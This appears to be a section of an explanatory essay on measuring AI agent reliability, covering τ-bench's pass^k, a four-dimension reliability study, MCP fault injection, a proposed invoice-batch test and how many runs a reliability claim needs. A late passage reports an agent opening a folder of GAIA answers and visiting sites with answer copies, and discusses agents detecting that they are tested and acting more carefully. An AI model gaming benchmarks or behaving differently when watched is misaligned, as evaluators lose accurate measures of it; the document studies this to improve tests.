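*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline. A language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes the database according to the company's rules. A run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

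A company needs its agent to serve the thousandth customer as well as the first, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. On the 115 retail tasks, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

The agent's pass^8 was still far above 0.61⁸, or about 2%, which is what it would be if the agent had a 61% chance of completing every task. It was higher because some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose the agent always completes a quarter of the tasks and completes each of the rest 48% of the time. It then succeeds 61% of the time on average, and its pass^8 is 25%, nearly all of it from the easy quarter. Success rates did vary widely between tasks when Yao and colleagues ran each task more than 40 times with another model, GPT-4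 Turbo.

Estimating pass^8 with any precision requires more than eight runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten runs, nine of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 20%. Raising 0.9 to the power of eight gives 43%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average.

A low pass^8 shows that results vary but not why. In this experiment, the researchers set the agent's randomness to the minimum and left the customer's high. Small differences in the customer's wording may therefore have determined the outcome of many runs.

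### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, went further and borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They divided reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in all:

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
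| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 research questions in GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which another team had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

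They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, their term for the success rate. In the team's online results, on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The newer model closed half of the gap to perfect accuracy but less than a fifth of the gap to perfect reliability.

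Princeton University's current leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, ranks the same 15 models. Their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, although their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark but only 0.61 on the other. The leaderboard doesn't yet cover the strongest current models.

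The scores partly reflect how the researchers defined reliability. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on every task therefore falls from 0.64 to 0. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model, from early 2024, completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. The score was high largely because the model failed so regularly.

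Defining reliability as consistency makes sense, since a company can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks. But under this definition reliability needn't rise with accuracy, so a slower rise in reliability is less alarming than it sounds. Testing each task only five times also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average, because chance produces uneven results in so few runs.

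A fault in the test itself can also look like consistency. The researchers found that a missing piece of software had made their agent fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file. Each of those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent until they fixed the problem.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

According to the leaderboard's robustness figures, the 15 agents lost an average of 14% of their original success rates when a model reworded the instructions the way a hurried user might type them (24% at worst), 5% when the data had different field names and date formats (18% at worst), and 3% when tools failed at random (19% at worst).

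The test's design may explain the surprising result that casual typing did more harm than broken tools. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and some may have changed what the task asked for. The tool faults were also very mild. The researchers' software made 20% of tool calls fail but automatically retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. An agent making 20 calls would have seen no errors in about two runs out of three.

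This may also explain why robustness to faults was no lower on GAIA's harder questions. Those questions take more steps, so an agent should meet more faults, but at this rate it would still meet very few.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used much harsher faults and found much larger losses. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects, had a model classify them, and injected faults in the same proportions. About 71% were error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. The fault was permanent in 91% of cases, so it recurred on every matching call.

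Two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, attempted 25 tasks in three harnesses, with and without faults. With faults, the average task-completion score from an AI judge fell by 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

Even with faults, 88% to 97% of runs ended normally, depending on the model and harness, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Someone who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have noticed little change, even though most of the agents' work had become much worse.

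The two studies tested different models on different tasks, but their results probably differ in large part because the faults in one lasted longer. Retrying gets an agent through a brief outage but doesn't help when a tool is permanently broken. If the only tool for the job never works, even a perfect agent will lose marks, and the best it can do is report the failure. To measure how well an agent copes, researchers also need to know what it could have achieved with the tools that still worked, and they should give credit for honestly reporting failure. Iannillo and colleagues add that public bug reports overrepresent permanent faults, because people are more likely to report problems they can reproduce.

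### A test with 400 invoices

None of these experiments varies only the length of a task. Rabanser and colleagues leave the growth of errors over long sessions to future research, and note that existing benchmarks last only minutes. Time horizons and the length groups of Khanal and colleagues compare short tasks with long ones, but they use different tasks at each length. A better test could be based on the month-end accounts.

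Researchers could start with a few thousand past invoices for which they know the correct entries. They would draw random batches of 25, 100 and 400 and shuffle the order, so that any invoice could come fourth in one run and four-hundredth in another. The agent would also process each invoice alone in a fresh session. Length would then vary while the difficulty of each invoice stayed the same. At first, the test would leave out jobs that get harder as the pile grows, such as spotting duplicates. (For work on documents, reversible edits like those in DELEGATE-52 would save the researchers from having to write correct answers.)

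The single-invoice sessions can be used to predict how the agent would do on longer batches if long runs didn't make it less accurate. If it gets 99.8% of invoices right when it handles them alone, it should finish 95% of the 25-invoice batches without an error, 82% of the 100-invoice batches and 45% of the 400-invoice batches. If it finishes only 20% of the 400-invoice batches without an error, something about long runs is making it less accurate.

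That could be the amount of text in the context window or the agent's own earlier mistakes. To check the first, researchers could pad a short run with harmless text until it is as long as a 400-invoice run. To check the second, they could plant an error. Recovery-Bench put agents into a mess that another model had left, but with a planted error, researchers know exactly what is wrong and when it began. After 100 invoices, the software would pause a run, save its state and continue it in three versions:

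- In the first, it makes a harmless change to the records, as a control.
- In the second, it changes one vendor's payment terms from 60 days to 30, as if the agent had entered them wrongly.
- In the third, it makes the same change but corrects it openly at invoice 200.

If only that vendor's later invoices go wrong, the agent has inherited the error. If other vendors' invoices also go wrong, the error has made the agent worse at its work generally. If they still go wrong after the correction, the agent resembles the surgical teams that were worn down by minor events even when they had compensated for them. The records would also show how many steps the agent took to notice the wrong terms, whether it found every entry that relied on them, and whether it did so before paying anyone.

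Researchers should vary the number of disturbances separately from their severity. They could plant one error of £100, ten of £100, one of £1,000 or ten of £1,000 in otherwise identical runs. Ten errors of £100 and one of £1,000 misstate the accounts by the same total, so that total can't explain any difference in how well the agent handles later invoices. For tool outages, severity could be the length of each outage: one call, ten calls or the rest of the run. Ten brief outages in a row might also do more harm than ten spread over the run, as in Rudolph and Repenning's model of interruptions, though probably only if the agent has a deadline or a limited number of steps.

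An evaluation should record how many invoices are right at the end of each run and where the first error occurred. Researchers could then measure the hazard rate, which is the chance of a first error on the next invoice, at each point in a run. If the rate stayed at 0.2% per invoice, about 66 of 200 runs of 400 invoices would have their first error in the first half. About 44 of the remaining 134 would have it in the second half. If the rate doubled halfway through, that number would be about 74, a difference too large to explain by chance.

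Researchers should also run each batch several times, with and without disturbances. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks. Its faults are random changes to the numbers inside the model, but the same design would work for errors in a ledger.

### What would count against friction

Almost any failure can be called friction afterwards, so researchers should write down beforehand which results the account rules out. Several would damage it.

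The agent might fail on the same few invoices in every run, wherever they come in the batch. Long batches would fail more often because they are more likely to contain one of those invoices. The success rates alone could look like those produced by a constant hazard, and only the repeated runs would show that the agent lacked a particular skill.

If the agent's success rate on long batches matches the rate predicted from single invoices, small errors accumulate only because more steps give more chances to fail. Wayne's second claim, that one setback makes the next harder to handle, would then be wrong for this agent and this task.

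Planted errors might harm only the entries they directly affect, so that ten small errors hurt later work no more than one does. Or the agent might complete 400 invoices as reliably as 25, perhaps because it repairs nearly all its errors. In that case, friction couldn't explain why the agent fails at long tasks elsewhere, and poor judgement or missing skills would be better explanations.

### How many runs?

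Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the true rate were only 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough runs to bring this below 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 independent runs without a failure. It can allow a failure or two if it does more runs:

| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
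|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Before testing starts, the company has to decide how many runs to do and how many failures to accept. If it kept testing until the results looked good enough, a poor agent would have many chances to pass by luck.

Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 runs without a failure. One that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. Small tests prove very little, though. Five successes out of five show only that the success rate is probably above 55%, and eight out of eight that it is probably above 69%.

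The runs also have to be independent. If the company runs 30 batches ten times each and failures tend to cluster in particular batches, the 300 runs provide much less information than one run on each of 300 different batches would. If differences between batches accounted for half of the variation in results, the 300 runs would be worth roughly 55 independent runs.

Comparing two conditions often takes fewer runs than showing that an agent is highly reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting that disturbances lower the success rate from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 runs with disturbances and 200 without. They would need far fewer to detect a drop as large as the one Iannillo and colleagues found.

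### Cost, realism and agents that know it is a test

A company that closes its books once a month would wait almost 25 years for 299 real runs, so it has to simulate most of them. Simulation can be cheap for short tasks. In 2024, one run of a τ-bench shop task cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so 299 runs would have cost about $180. But Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* page lists a cost of $562 for one pass through the GAIA questions, so 299 passes would have cost about $168,000.

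The cost of a run can grow faster than its length. An agent that rereads its whole history at every step reads about 100 times as much text in 400 steps as in 40, and reading accounted for 96% of the agent's cost in τ-bench. Continuing several versions of a run from one saved state reduces the cost, because the agent does the first part only once. But the versions share that part, so they don't count as separate runs when the company claims 99% reliability.

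Planted errors may also differ from the ones agents actually make. In Tsui's experiments, agents rarely caught mistakes that models had made naturally, even when the mistakes appeared to be someone else's, so a test with crude planted errors could overstate an agent's ability to repair errors. Researchers could instead plant real mistakes from the agent's earlier runs in new ones. Public bug reports contain too many permanent faults, so a company could base simulated outages on the timing and length of those in its own logs. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers replay the same fault after changing an agent, to see whether the change fixed the problem.

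An agent may also find the answers or work out that it is being tested. Princeton's team found that the agent could open a folder containing GAIA's correct answers, that file names revealed which benchmark it was working on, and that it sometimes went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems. Using private invoices would keep the agent from finding published answers, but a strange-looking planted error can still reveal the test. An agent that finds a million-pound invoice from a stationery shop may start checking everything more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Researchers should therefore plant errors that look ordinary and leave many runs without any.

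A company can also check its test against real work. The agent could process each month's invoices alongside the accountants, without permission to post entries or pay anyone, and the company could compare the two ledgers. Missing documents, outages and late corrections would then occur without anyone planting them. A dozen months would be far too few to prove 99% reliability, but if the agent kept failing on real invoices after doing well on simulated ones, the company would know that its test had left out something important.
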